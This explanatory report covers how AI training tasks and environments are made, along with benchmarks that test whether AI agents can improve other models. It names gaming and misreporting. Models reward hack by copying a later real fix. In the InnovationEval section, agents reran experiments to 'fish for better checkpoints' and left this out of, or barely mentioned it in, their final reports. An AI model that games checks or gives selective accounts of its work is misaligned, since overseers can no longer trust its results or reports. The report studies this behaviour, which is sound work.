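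A stronger model can also supply tasks without supplying solutions to imitate. When Liu, Jin and colleagues used a fixed 32B model as the proposer for their 4B solver, the solver scored 43.0, compared with 44.9 when the 4B model learned to write questions from documents. Liu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a fixed set of games in advance, and their 30B solver scored 53.0, compared with 58.3 when trained on SPADE's games. Distillation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gains in these two systems. The comparisons also show that adapting the tasks to the solver helps, though the GPT-5.5 set differed from SPADE's games in other ways.

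### The people who make the tasks

Large AI companies still buy many of their training tasks. In January 2026, Barber and Denain reported on this market for Epoch AI, a research institute, after hearing from 18 people at AI companies and the firms that supply them. Specialist startups and older data companies, such as Surge and Mercor, build training environments. AI companies also have their own teams to build them, and some work with software firms that know their own products well.

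An environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website, and a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. A program checks the solver's answer. For other tasks, the grader may be a set of software tests or a language model with a rubric.

A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

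A bad task can waste more money in training than it cost to make. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task. A broken $200 task could therefore waste 12 times its price in computation.

The people interviewed considered resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality. A model asked to fix a bug, for example, may look through the project's later history and copy the real fix. Finding such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

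Tasks also need to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, so another person has to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

One founder said the biggest bottleneck was keeping quality high while making more tasks. Experts are fairly easy to find, but harder to manage and check. A researcher worried about how to ensure that contractors weren't using language models to write the tasks. A company that pays for outside expertise could end up paying a contractor for output from its own model.

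### Greenblatt's argument about better environments

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argued against expecting a sudden jump in ability from replacing poor training environments with better ones. Greenblatt expected better environments to contribute a lot to progress, but thought they had probably already contributed to progress in 2024 and 2025. Further improvements would then help keep progress on its existing trend, and progress would slow without them.

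The most relevant objection is that AI will soon build good environments itself. Greenblatt replied that models would help people build mediocre environments well before they could build excellent ones alone, so the effect should grow gradually. He guessed that a new type of high-quality environment takes engineers a few days to make. A model might therefore need to complete day-long tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in about three years. He accepted that models building their own environments could eventually speed up progress.

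SPADE supports the idea that the change is gradual. In 2026, a 30B model could write thousands of small games that improved its own performance, but the games were far simpler than a working copy of Slack. Liu, Yu and colleagues note that the proposer can't write environments more complex than its base model can express.

AI laboratories have published little about how many of their training environments are now written by models. The LessWrong post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes AI agents speeding up every part of the work, including interviews with the experts whose jobs the tasks imitate. It also cites a November 2026 report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the rate of progress in Anthropic's AI research had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI.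 This is some evidence that AI is helping to improve AI, but it covers research in general, not only training environments, and Anthropic prevented METR from publishing some of the data.

### Testing whether models can improve models

RSI Bench measures how well AI agents do research that could improve other models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, such as choosing training data or designing a model. Each agent starts with a working method, runs experiments and submits an improved version, which the benchmark scores on a hidden test:

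$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best possible} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the original method solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent scores 71. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9. No model averaged more than 6.2 on pretraining tasks. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They report that agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

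The best possible score may be unattainable, so a score of 29.7 doesn't mean that an agent is 30% as good as a researcher. Some tasks set the best score at zero loss, where loss measures how badly a model predicts its data. No model can predict every word of ordinary text, so none can reach zero loss on it. Reducing the loss from 3.0 to 2.8 would score only 6.7, even though it could be a valuable improvement. The pretraining scores may therefore be low partly because of how the scale is defined.

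Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares agents' inventions with a human discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better training technique. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. That technique has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement on a generous assessment, but only 15% after allowing for its slower training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

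Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance variation. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its final report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Experiments give an agent outside information, but the agent can still select the results that make its work look good.

Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, also failed to match its result. The agents therefore had trouble making the idea work as well as coming up with it. But the test covers only one discovery and a few agents, and AI research involves many kinds of work.

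Neither benchmark tests whether a model can improve by training on tasks it sets itself. People chose the research problems and the measures of success, and the agents did not train on their own results. A model could improve through self-play, as AlphaZero did at chess, without being able to invent a better training method. An agent could do well on RSI Bench but be poor at choosing useful tasks for itself.

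A task in the preview of OpenRSI's benchmark, the OpenRSI Index, comes closer. An agent creates artificial reinforcement learning tasks in five domains to train a 122B model, so the results could show whether an agent can write tasks that improve another model. People still choose the domains and supply the fixed graders, and a single run takes 20,864 H100-hours.
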